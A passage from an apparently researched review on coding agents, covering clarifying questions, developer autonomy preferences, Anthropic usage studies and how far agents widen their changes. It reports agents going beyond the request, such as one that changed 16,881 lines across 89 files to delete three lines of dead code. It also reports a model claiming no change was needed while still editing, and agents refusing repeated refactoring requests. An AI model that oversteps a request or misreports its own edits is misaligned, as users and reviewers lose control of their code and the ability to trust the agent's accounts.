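| Intent agent, as in *Ask or Assume?* | 34% | 20% | 26% | about 410 |
| ClarifyGPT, an older method | 20% | 29% | 24% | about 980 |
| CONTRA | 50% | 37% | 42% | about 505 |

ClarifyGPT writes several programs from the same request and asks questions when the programs behave differently. It gets nearly the same F1 as plain prompting but asks more than five times as many questions, which a developer would notice. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it weights precision and recall equally, no matter how harmful a mistake or how disruptive an interruption would be.

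The intent agent did only slightly better than plain prompting here, both in this case and on average across the four models tested (27% against 25%). It has no record of exploration to read in a short problem, so its advantage may be specific to repositories.

CONTRA averaged an F1 of 41% across the four models, 14 percentage points above the best alternative. However, its central check discards some good questions along with the bad ones. When the researchers removed it in a test with GPT-5-mini, recall rose from 35% to 39%, while precision fell from 36% to 28%. The check also requires six trial programs for every candidate question that survives the earlier filters, which is a lot of computation for a one-line fix. Still, ready-made harnesses have plenty of room for improvement. With a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code reached an F1 of 10%, OpenHands 11% and CONTRA 20%.

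An agent can notice a gap in a short problem from the start, but the obstacles in *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) surface only as the agent explores. The benchmark uses software engineering and database tasks, with obstacles such as contradictory information. When frontier models had to decide whether to ask, none recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with full information.

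*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests whether agents take into account the damage their actions could do. It uses 69 families of server-administration tasks and separately varies the clarity of the request, the clarity of the target and the potential damage. Across five configurations of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, cues about the damage had only a weak effect on behaviour. Unclear targets accounted for most of the cases in which an agent acted on the wrong target.

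### Newer models on larger jobs

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from SWE-Clar, which Li and colleagues adapted from 100 Upwork commissions for new software. The agent first questions a simulated client, with no limit on how long, then builds the software without further help. It passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%. The weakest of the nine models, GLM-5.3 Flash, passed 39%.

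For two cheaper models, the researchers also measured results when the model had no client to ask and when it received the complete requirements at the start. The next table compares these results with those from *Ask or Assume?*.

| Test and model | No questions | With questions | Complete information | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ask or Assume?*, Sonnet 4.5, single agent | 55% | 61% | 70% | 41% |
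| *Ask or Assume?*, Sonnet 4.5, with intent agent | 55% | 69% | 70% | 94% |
| SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| SWE-Clar, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

The jump from 6% to 49% probably exaggerates how much asking helps in ordinary work. The acceptance tests call the software in a specific way and expect specific inputs and outputs, and an agent may be able to learn these details only from the client. A reasonable program can fail the tests without them. Still, asking also helped when Scale Labs tested agents on long, underspecified tasks. Questions recovered much of the lost performance on every dataset, but never all of it.

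Even the newest models stop asking early. SWE-Clar's agents had instructions to clarify what mattered, no limit on questions and a client who never tired of them. They nevertheless ended the conversation with full details on only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the brief, depending on the model. (They could infer some of the rest from the files supplied. In a separate quiz on the requirements, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%.)

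Fang and colleagues concluded from ClarifyCodeBench that being good at coding doesn't make a model good at clarifying. SWE-Clar suggests that the two skills do go together, since quiz scores and pass rates correlate at 0.89 across its nine models. The results are compatible because ClarifyCodeBench mostly tests whether a model chooses to ask, while SWE-Clar tells the model to ask and then measures how well it understood the client. Stronger models may well be better at discussing requirements but no more inclined to start the discussion.

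Li and colleagues also let the two cheaper models mix questions with coding instead of asking everything first. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%, and both scored lower on the quiz. The researchers suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers, but the agents may also just have asked less once they started building. Either way, the result supports settling as much as possible at the start of a large project. It's weaker evidence against asking mid-task on a bug fix, where Edwards and Schuster's pair asked nearly half of its questions midway and did well.

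### What simulated users leave out

In all of these tests, the user answers immediately and willingly shares what it knows. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. Some benchmarks penalize questions, through precision or a discount for late hits, but their users never lose their train of thought or give up on the agent.

In *Ask or Assume?*, the pair using Sonnet 4.5 asked about 1,050 questions in total and solved 73 more issues than the agent that couldn't ask, or roughly 14 questions per extra issue solved. If each question took two minutes to answer, each extra fix would take about half an hour of someone's time, which many developers would accept. If each question also broke their concentration for ten minutes, the total would be nearly three hours, and many would rather fix the issue themselves. Reducing this burden on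 users is one of the aims of *Asking What Matters*.

*ClarifyGPT* (2023) began with ten human participants and switched to simulated users because human tests were expensive and hard to reproduce. But simulated users aren't fully reliable, even at relaying facts. SWE-Clar had a second model review each of its simulated client's 4,418 draft replies. The reviewer sent back 561, and about 300 of those were wrong, although the client had been given the complete requirements. Benchmarks without such a reviewer presumably pass some wrong answers on to the agent.

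The gaps are also artificial. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real issues that human annotators had judged underspecified. The real issues contained more error messages, code snippets and steps to reproduce the problem, along with half-finished thoughts. The summaries kept only 18% of the words of the original issue on average. Real users seem to leave partial clues to information that the benchmark removes entirely. An agent can search a codebase for an error message, so asking may help less in practice than in the test. A request full of technical detail also looks complete, so agents may overlook real gaps even more often than they overlook the benchmark's. *ClarEval* had two experts rate 50 of its requests for naturalness, and the ratings were close to those for real Stack Overflow questions (4.12 and 4.25 out of 5). But a request can sound natural and still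 leave out different information than people usually do.

SWE-Together, a 2026 benchmark by Wu, Zhao and colleagues, starts from recordings of real coding sessions. As Li and colleagues describe it, a simulated user gives feedback throughout the work, and the benchmark measures whether the code is right, how much correction the agent needed, and whether the simulated user stayed faithful to what the original user asked for. Although the user is simulated, this is closer to how people work, since many developers would rather correct an agent than answer questions in advance.

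All of these benchmarks also need a correct answer recorded before the agent starts. Real users often haven't decided what they want, and may only find out when they see a first version. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about how far a change should go. *Ambig-SWE*, for instance, instructs every agent to make minimal changes, so the agent has no reason to ask whether the user would like the date module cleaned up too.

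## What do developers want: more questions or more autonomy?

Real users are less patient than the simulated ones in these tests, and when researchers ask them what they want, many want both questions and autonomy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check-in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. But 80% used agents to finish tasks faster and 64% to offload tedious work, which is hard to do if the agent keeps coming back. (The sample isn't representative. Nearly two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had completed them suspiciously fast.)

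### The case for asking

Many developers want to keep control of work they answer for. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI in their work, and rated their 1,535 answers about particular tasks by the most autonomy the developer would accept. In 74% of answers, AI could at most produce work that took effect only once the developer approved it. In 10%, it could go ahead unless the developer vetoed it, and in 16% the developer accepted full automation. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI go beyond advising and produce the work. One developer said that approving a change in code review "puts my name on it".

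This is good evidence that developers want oversight, but weaker evidence that they want questions. Someone who insists on approving the final diff may be perfectly happy for the agent to work in silence until then. The 74% may also be a little high, since one of the survey's two open questions asked what people did *not* want AI to handle, and any refusal in a reply capped its rating. (Choudhuri and colleagues expect a bias the other way, because Microsoft has a pro-AI culture.)

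Developers also have reason to worry about losing track of their own code. In the survey of 203 users, 51% said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people recreated a program and then extended it, using an agent mode that edits the user's code directly and a chat mode that provides high-level syntax. According to its subtitle, coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. Clarifying questions would probably improve understanding only a little. A user who is asked "Day first or month first?" learns about one decision but still won't know how the export code works.

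The most direct argument for questions is that they prevent rework. *From Delegation to Action Approval* quotes a survey respondent who complained of spending more time "explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". Respondents who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task were more likely than others to want agents to pause when instructions are ambiguous (66% against 40%). So people seem to want questions where they have seen agents go wrong, though a one-off survey can't show whether the experience or the preference came first.

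### The case for acting

Acting without asking seems most appealing when the user is away. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that this stops users from starting a large task and walking away. A clarifying question that halts the work has the same effect.

Even a user who is present may not want another thing to respond to. In the survey of 203 users, 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Developers also seem to want relief from hard work especially. Choudhuri and colleagues found that the more demanding a task was, the more willing people were to let AI make decisions by default.

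One developer in that study, very experienced with AI, argued that if a person words the task correctly, "the actual implementation shouldn't require too much oversight". This argument for leaving the agent alone assumes that the agent knows what the user wants, in which case a good agent would have little reason to ask anyway. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. Presumably hardly anyone wants to answer questions of the first kind. The conflict arises when only the user can fill the gap but has left or is concentrating on something else.

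### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records of Claude Code sessions, which show what users do rather than what they say they want in surveys. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions with full auto-approval, meaning the agent acted without any manual approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A typical session has about four turns, so if interruptions were equally likely in every turn, a new user would interrupt in roughly 19% of sessions and an experienced one in 31%.

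Anthropic attributes the change to people moving from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but some of the change may have other causes. Manual approval is the default, so new users include many who haven't yet found the auto-approve setting. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

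Anthropic had Claude read a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
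| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the first and third reasons for stopping, 48% together, clearly involve clarifying questions. A good question might have prevented some of the interruptions in which people supplied context or corrections, but it wouldn't have helped with most of the rest. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, a user asked for an update to a README file (a project's introductory document). Although the request needed no clarification, the agent began running installation commands instead, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

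Secondary accounts of Anthropic's study report different comparisons of how often Claude asks for clarification. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude asks more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on minimal-complexity ones. Kostov's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a forum post that reproduces the study's summary, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asks more than twice as often as humans interrupt it. The study's main text makes the first comparison and adds that Claude asks more often than people interrupt. The two accounts seem to draw on different parts of the study, and both can be true. Anthropic acknowledges that neither comparison shows that Claude asked at the right moments.

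Anthropic was also studying its own product, and some of its conclusions suit it commercially, such as the claim that models can handle more autonomy than people give them and the advice against requiring human approval of every action. The company trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so how often it asks partly reflects that policy. The researchers couldn't check Claude's classifications against the underlying sessions because of privacy constraints. The auto-approval and interruption rates presumably come straight from usage logs, which makes them more reliable than the reasons in the table.

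### Why auto-approval doesn't mean "don't ask"

Auto-approval gives the agent permission to act but doesn't tell it what the user means, so the auto-approval figures don't show that experienced users want fewer clarifying questions. Anthropic's auto mode, a compromise between manual approval and no approval, uses a classifier to check each action for potentially destructive behavior, such as mass deletion of files. The classifier would presumably allow a one-line fix that used the wrong date format, because the fix isn't destructive.

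Auto-approval can even make a question more valuable. A user who approves each edit can notice the wrong format before the agent writes it, though many people approve prompts without reading them closely. Without that check, the agent can build on a bad guess for longer. But people who use this setting can want quite different things. Someone who turns it on because they are about to leave their desk probably wants no questions for the next hour, and might welcome several before they go.

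More direct evidence would show whether, as people gain experience, they answer clarifying questions, ignore them or tell the agent to decide for itself. The published study breaks down the rate of questions by task complexity, not by how experienced the user is.

### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but 20% of execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

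The data only show who made each decision, so they don't establish that developers want agents to ask what to do and decide for themselves how to do it. If Claude picked a date format without asking, the decision counted as Claude's whether or not the user would have liked a say. The categories also don't neatly match the choices people care about. "Which files to change" counts as execution, but a user would object if the agent rewrote the date module along with the export.

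The same study found that Claude did more per prompt for people who seemed to know the subject, taking about 12 actions in sessions rated expert and 5 in those rated novice. Much of this gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After controls for the type of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, expert sessions had about 41% more actions per prompt than novice ones, or about 9% for each of the four steps between the ratings, compounded. Before the controls, the gap was 140%.

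Experts may simply leave less out of their requests rather than want more autonomy for its own sake, since the model's expertise ratings depended partly on how precisely people framed their directions. In terms of the asking rule, the agent is less likely to guess wrong about an expert's request, and the expert is more likely to have a useful answer if it asks. Novices leave more gaps, so they most need an agent to notice what is missing, but they may be the least able to answer its questions. Verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, occurred in 15% of sessions rated novice and 28–33% of those rated intermediate or higher.

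### An experiment on uninvited help

Usage records can't separate the effect of an agent's initiative from the kind of person who chooses it. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) separated the two with a small experiment. Eighteen programmers each did three Python tasks of up to 30 minutes, using a different version of a GPT-4 assistant for each. After each task, they rated how disruptive the assistant was on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers also timed how long people took to interpret each response.

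| Version | Mean disruption rating | Mean time to interpret a response |
|---|---|---|
| Responds only to prompts and code comments | 1.56 | 34.5 seconds |
| Also offers help and edits code uninvited | 4.61 | 19.8 seconds |
| As above, with a visible cursor and discussion threads attached to the code | 3.78 | 18.7 seconds |

Both proactive versions were significantly more disruptive than the first. According to the paper's abstract, the cursor and threads reduced disruption, but the difference in ratings between the two proactive versions wasn't statistically significant. Some participants felt that the proactive versions made them more efficient, but task times, which averaged about 17 minutes, didn't differ significantly between versions.

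People made use of 53% of the 398 uninvited interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. Timing mattered a lot. People engaged with two-thirds of the interventions that came just after they ran the program, but ignored about half of those that came when they finished a block of code. Many of the latter merely acknowledged the code and offered more help. Long pauses were a bad time to step in because the person was often thinking. An agent with a question should probably wait for a natural break, but inactivity alone isn't a reliable sign of one.

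Pu and colleagues stress that implementation, the stage of writing planned code, had more disruptions than any other stage, 18 of the 55 recorded. But it also accounted for 38% of all interactions, so its rate was about 5 disruptions per 100 interactions. The rate was 1.5 for debugging and 11 for the other stages excluding refactoring, which were mainly analysing, designing and organising code. The counts are small, but they suggest that it is worse to interrupt people when they are working out what to do, or tidying up by hand, than when they are writing code.

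These participants were writing code themselves, in a single file with little at stake. Someone who has delegated a whole task has no train of thought about that code to lose, though they may well have one about something else. The participants' mixed feelings probably apply better to delegated work. Nine came to rely on the AI to write the code and settled into observing and reviewing, and some worried about losing control or no longer understanding the code. One said, "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt".

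### Between people, between tasks, before and after

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between individual developers. In the survey of 203 users, respondents rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. Similarly, Choudhuri and colleagues found that the traits and task features they measured explained only 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy, but allowing each respondent their own baseline raised this to 49%. Respondents with more AI experience or a higher tolerance of risk tended to accept more autonomy, but most of the difference between people remains unexplained. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, the 15 developers who finished also varied widely in how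 much control they wanted and how proactive they wanted the AI to be.

Developers also differ in how much they tell the agent. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), those who handed over a whole problem at once supplied expert knowledge in 47% of their prompts for code changes, compared with 64% for those who worked through it in steps. Developers who hand over a whole problem may therefore give the agent more reason to ask questions.

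The 2.1% figure captures only how much an activity raises or lowers autonomy for everyone, so it doesn't mean that the task hardly matters. If one developer trusts agents with tests but not documentation, and another does the reverse, that difference ends up in the remaining 70%, together with measurement error. "Writing code" also covers jobs with very different stakes. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, draws on a survey of developers to argue that one programmer may want strict oversight of some files or actions and much lighter oversight of others. Choudhuri and colleagues found that people gave up less control over work they identified with, so a developer may want no questions about documentation but a say in every change to a module they are proud of.

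The third disagreement is between what a user says beforehand and how the same user feels afterwards. *Hedwig* explains that preferences can change as people build trust, run into mistakes or face higher stakes, so it is hard for them to specify in advance how much autonomy they want. One participant in the study by Pu and colleagues, who had already tried the other two versions, complained that the prompt-only version wasn't proactive enough. Another was "extremely uncomfortable" with such automation but said in the same interview that they would love to have it.

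Luck probably widens this gap. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of guessing the date format wrong, and a mistake would waste enough time that asking is the better choice. If it guesses anyway, seven users in ten get the right format without interruption and will understandably be pleased. If it asks, the same seven may feel that it should have known. But if it guesses wrong, even someone who said "just fix it" may decide that it should obviously have checked. Users therefore judge the decision largely by how the guess turned out, although its quality depends on what the agent knew at the time.

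People also sometimes misjudge how well the work went. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites a study in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, when they had actually taken 19% longer. People's answers also depend on when they are asked. A developer may be happy with a silent fix on the day but regret it a month later, when they have to extend code they never understood. *(Im)Paired Programming* asked its participants whether they had expected to extend or modify the code they submitted, since people who expect to return to their code may read it more carefully the first time.

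## Should an agent make the smallest change or improve the surrounding code?

Whoever extends the code later has to work with everything the agent changed. Long before agents wrote code, programmers disagreed about whether to improve surrounding code while making a change. Most published advice favours narrow changes. Google's engineering guide *Small CLs* recommends one self-contained change per changelist (CL), a set of edits reviewed together. It says refactoring should usually go in a separate changelist from a bug fix, although a small clean-up, such as renaming a local variable, can go in with the fix. Kent Beck's *Structure & Behavior PRs* is stricter and says every pull request should change either the code's structure or its behaviour, never both.

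### Why keep a change narrow?

Suppose the agent fixes the date format and, in the same diff, merges the date module's two near-identical formatting functions. The fix should change what the export prints, but the merge shouldn't change any behavior, so the reviewer has to work out which standard applies to each line. Researchers call this a tangled change. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which people answered review questions more accurately when they saw a tangled change split into groups of related edits.

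A narrow change is also easier to undo. If the merged function breaks the invoices, reverting the commit also brings back the export bug. *Refactorings should be atomic*, by the blogger Jason, makes this objection to refactoring in the middle of a change. The UK Home Office's *Make small changes* adds that a failure is most likely due to a recent change, so small changes leave less to search and roll back.

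Single-purpose commits also make bugs easier to trace months later. Developers often track down a bug with `git bisect`, which tests past versions of the code until it finds the commit that introduced the bug. That commit is a much better clue if it does one thing rather than five. Jiang, Kim and colleagues tested this on 453 patches in which agents had broken tests that used to pass. They split each patch into ordered commits, ran the bisect, and gave the results to other agents to repair the damage. The repair rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% with one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% with another. Two other splitting methods helped only about a third as much. These methods don't ensure that the code runs after every commit and apparently came without a bisect result, so much of the gain probably came from identifying the commit that introduced the bug.

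Human developers also tangle their changes. Herzig and Zeller found tangled changes in up to 15% of bug-fixing commits across several Java projects, according to *LLM-Based Detection of Tangled Code Changes for Higher-Quality Method-Level Bug Datasets* (2025). The same paper cites later work in which only 22–38% of the lines in bug-fixing commits contributed to the fix. Some of the other lines are presumably tests and documentation that belong with the fix, so this figure doesn't measure scope creep. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) warns that a program-repair model trained on such commits may learn to mix repairs with other changes. Today's agents may have learned to tangle changes in a similar way.

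Extra changes can also break things. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,691 patches that agents wrote for 128 Java issues, none of which was mainly about refactoring. The odds that a patch compiled were 58% lower if it contained refactoring, after controlling for task difficulty, model and patch size. If a patch without refactoring had a 50% chance of compiling, a comparable patch with refactoring would have about a 30% chance. In one case, an agent was asked to support a new three-parameter version of a method. It added a third parameter to the existing two-parameter version, which the rest of the library still required, and the code no longer compiled.

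The 58% figure is only an association. An agent that misunderstands the code may be more likely both to restructure it and to break it. Tian and colleagues also found no significant link between refactoring and whether a patch resolved the issue. But the worst cases are still worrying. In one that they describe, an agent had to delete three lines of dead code and instead changed 16,881 lines across 89 files.

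### What can a narrow fix leave behind?

Now suppose the export gets its format from a shared function in the date module, and that function puts the month first. The invoices have the same defect, but nobody has complained about them yet. The agent can override the format in the export and close the ticket. When someone complains about the invoices, another agent adds an override there too. After a few more overrides, nobody can change the company's date format in one place, even though reviewers correctly judged each small patch harmless.

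*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a bug in matplotlib, a Python plotting library, where clearing a plot's axes wiped out settings that hid some of the labels. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a 45-line patch that restored the settings after the library had wiped them out, and the patch failed the hidden tests. When the model worked with a reviewer and a critic that challenged the review, it instead removed the overly broad reset that had caused the problem. That patch was about 20 lines long and passed. Fixing the cause took less code than fixing the symptom, but the agent had to look beyond the place where the problem appeared.

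People who maintain code evidently regard some restructuring as part of the job. In the data from Tian and colleagues, 37% of the human fixes contained refactoring, compared with 21% of the agents' patches. For issues where the human had refactored, 70% of the agents' patches did not. For the others, 17% of the agents' patches refactored when the human hadn't. These agents therefore left out restructuring more often than they added it, though the models date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones may behave differently. (Tian and colleagues also report that agents used 73 kinds of refactoring and humans only 46, but they had 29 times as many agent patches in which to find them.)

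Timing is another reason to make the broad change. An agent that has just read the date module and run its tests can clean it up with little extra effort, whereas nobody may act on a note to do it later. The advice to keep changes narrow doesn't really answer this, because it concerns how to package a clean-up. Jason considers regular refactoring the only way to avoid technical debt, the extra future work that messy code causes, and does it separately from other work. Google suggests that a refactoring-only changelist can make a later feature cleaner. *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter from O'Reilly's book on software engineering at Google, explains that the company stopped making sweeping changes in one go but still wants to improve its infrastructure continually.

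*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits to Java projects, 89% of them by Codex. The agents' refactoring made the code slightly smaller and less complex, but didn't consistently reduce the number of known design problems. Human refactoring has had mixed results too. The paper cites a dedicated effort on Windows 7 that significantly reduced defects after release, and a study in which fewer than 10% of refactorings removed signs of poor design while over 30% introduced new ones. Tidying code during another task may be worth much less than a planned clean-up.

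Agents do a lot of incidental refactoring. In the commits that Horikawa and colleagues studied, 37% of refactorings were in commits whose messages didn't declare refactoring. The true share is probably higher, because the study used a very broad list of keywords to identify declared refactoring. For example, a variable renamed in a commit called "Fix date bug in export" would count as declared because the message contains "fix".

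Maintainers merge most of the pull requests that agents send them, but this is weak evidence that they welcome such extras. They merged 87% of the 12,256 pull requests behind those commits, but most of these weren't specifically about refactoring. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) covers 438 pull requests whose purpose was refactoring, so somebody presumably wanted the changes. Maintainers merged 322 of them (74%). A merge doesn't always mean that someone looked closely, since 129 of the 322 introduced new warnings from the code checker Pylint and 27 introduced new ones from Bandit, which looks for security problems.

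### Four classes of change

Most of this disagreement is about one kind of change. It helps to sort edits by how they relate to the request:

| Class | Examples in the export task | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the request | The line that sets the export's date format | Make the change |
| Necessary for the request to work | The export test that expects the old format; a nightly job that reads the spreadsheet and would crash on the new format | Make the change and mention it |
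| Merely related | Merging the two formatting functions; correcting the invoices' dates | Leave it and offer it separately |
| Unrelated | Repairing an invoice test that fails for another reason; updating the spreadsheet library | Leave it, and report it if it looks serious |

The first two classes are within scope and the fourth is outside it. An agent that fixes the format but lets the nightly job crash has changed too little, even if the diff looks tidy. Reasonable users differ on the third class.

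How an edit is classified can depend on the codebase. If the export has its own format setting, changing the shared function is related to the request but not required by it. If the export can only use the shared function, the agent has to either change that function, which alters the invoices, or write an override, which makes the code messier. The user hasn't specified which, and the results are visibly different, so this is a good time to ask.

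Project rules can also affect how much an agent should change. In *Composer having a run on neglecting rules* (2026), a forum post, a Cursor user reports asking an agent to add new states to a control module. The agent also split up an existing routine and added four small helper functions. The user had a rule against single-use helpers, but a convention for that module allowed some of them. Someone who didn't know the project's rules couldn't have told from the diff whether the helpers were welcome.

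Tian and colleagues automated a similar sorting with a language model, which judges whether each refactoring was necessary for the fix and whether it was safe. Refactorings that were both are kept, necessary but unsafe ones are repaired, and the rest are removed. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 54% of the agents' refactorings necessary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 42% necessary. These figures rest on the models' judgments, which clearly differ, but they suggest that a good part of agents' refactoring belongs in the second class and isn't overreach.

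Among patches that the two models flagged and that hadn't yet resolved their issues, revision raised the share that compiled from 20% to 30% with DeepSeek and from 19% to 47% with Gemini. Some of this gain may come simply from giving a second model a chance to repair the code. Only 6 of the 476 patches revised with DeepSeek and 16 of the 370 revised with Gemini went on to pass all the tests, so unnecessary refactoring was seldom their only problem.

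### A 24-line patch and a 32-line patch

Qiu and Gill give another example, in which a reasonable-sounding doubt leads an agent to widen its task. The issue, astropy-14182, is a request for a Python astronomy library to support a `header_rows` argument when writing tables as reStructuredText, a plain-text format. Working alone, Sonnet 4.5 wrote a 24-line patch that passed the argument through the writer's `__init__` and `write` methods. The patch passed the hidden tests.

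With the reviewer and critic, the model wrote 32 lines. During planning, the reviewer asked what would happen if the user called `read()` separately, and the critic didn't reject the question as out of scope. The main agent then added a `read()` method and removed a class variable, `start_line = 3`. This patch failed. Qiu and Gill conclude that the discussion turned a speculative concern into scope creep.

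One case can illustrate that mechanism but can't prove that wider patches tend to fail, and this case is weaker evidence than it looks. Hidden tests don't measure scope, so the larger patch must have got something wrong, and Qiu and Gill don't report how it performs without the extra changes. The fix that astropy's own developers merged also removes `start_line` and adds a `read()` method, because extra header rows move the line on which the data begin. Going by the request, reading a table is only related to writing one, but the maintainers evidently treated it as part of the job. The reviewer's question was therefore probably a good one, and the agent may just have handled it badly.

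The reviewer and critic also seem to have done more good than harm. With them, the model solved 75.2% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.6% alone, though it used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

### Refactoring for as long as someone asks

An agent can also change too much because the user keeps asking. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated developer ask Codex or Claude Code to refactor the same program ten times in one session, without naming a file, a goal or a reason. They tested five models on 60 Java programs (50 short solutions to standard algorithm problems and 10 highly graded student assignments), for a total of 3,000 turns.

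The agents left the code alone in 454 turns, or 15%. They explicitly refused in 378 of these and asked for a concrete goal in 275, sometimes doing both. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first made no edit on about the third turn on average, while the three GPT models typically kept editing until about the tenth. Before first stopping, the models changed between 8 and 31 times as many lines as the original program contained. The models often resumed editing after they stopped. After its first stop, Opus changed another 6.7 times as many lines as the original contained.

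These figures show persistent churn, but the programs weren't quite as perfect as the study design assumes. Complexity and other quality measures improved sharply after the first round and then levelled off, so agreeing to refactor once was reasonable. The later rounds are much harder to defend because they mostly added code and made classes depend more on one another. On the short programs, Opus added an average of 42 classes and methods and deleted fewer than 7. The researchers didn't check whether the code still worked after these changes.

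I would discount one of their more striking results.

According to the paper, when Opus worked on the student assignments, it edited the code in 72% of the turns in which it claimed that no change was needed. The researchers found those claims with a keyword search, and across the whole study, 28% of the turns the search flagged contained edits. They count flagged turns with edits as false positives when they assess the search and as contradictions when they assess the agents. Some are probably real contradictions and others keyword errors, but the published numbers don't separate them.

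The user asked for every round of refactoring, so this churn isn't overreach. An agent that tidies the date module uninvited puts its own judgement ahead of the request, whereas these agents followed a request that had stopped making sense. Training an agent to stick more closely to instructions might reduce uninvited changes but make needless refactoring on request worse. Refusing a fifth round isn't obviously right either, since the user may really want it, so asking for a concrete goal seems better.

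### Why line counts are a poor measure of scope

A reviewer's time depends partly on the length of the diff, so size is worth tracking. Under Google's guidance, a 100-line change is usually reasonable, while a 1,000-line change, or a 200-line change spread over 50 files, is usually too large. The guidance also defines a small change by its focus and calls for related tests in the same changelist, even though they lengthen it. A testing handout from Google notes that changing the type of one argument in a public method may require editing dozens of files. That can still be a single focused change. But editing one line of the shared date function can alter every invoice the company sends.

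Dividing by the size of the program creates a different problem, because it can exaggerate differences in the amount of editing. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, GPT-5.4 changed 31 times the original length on the short programs but only 0.88 times on the student assignments. That would be 3,100 changed lines for a 100-line program and about 1,500 for a 1,700-line assignment, so a 35-fold difference in the ratio corresponds to only about a twofold difference in the number of changed lines.

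Researchers can also compare the agent's patch with a human one. Tian and colleagues use this measure as a control in their analysis:

$$\text{line coverage} = \frac{|L_{\text{agent}} \cap L_{\text{human}}|}{|L_{\text{human}}|}$$

Here $L_{\text{agent}}$ and $L_{\text{human}}$ are the sets of lines that each patch modifies in the files the human changed. The measure shows how much of the human's change the agent also made, but extra edits don't lower the score. An agent that rewrote those files completely would score 100%. Penalising every line outside the human patch wouldn't solve this, because many bugs have several good fixes and the human patch may also include cleanup.

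Some of the training described earlier rewards small patches, which also gives an agent an incentive to save lines in the wrong places. The agent could skip the test for the new date format, or override the format in the export when the fault is in the shared function.

A better test is whether the agent can justify each changed line from the request. Suppose a 40-line diff contains one line that sets the format, 12 lines of tests and 27 lines that update other code the new format would break. All 40 pass. A three-line diff that sets the format and renames two spreadsheet columns fails on two of its three lines, although it is far shorter. A reviewer can often check a doubtful edit by imagining it gone. If the export would still be right and everything else would still work, the edit wasn't necessary. (Tests are an exception, since the export would work without them, but most teams would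 consider them implied.)

The weak point is that a language model can justify almost anything. "The two functions were nearly identical" is true, but it doesn't connect merging them to the date bug. For an edit that is merely related, the connection has to come from something the user or the team has said, such as a project file that asks agents to remove duplicate code.

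## How often do coding agents go beyond what was asked?

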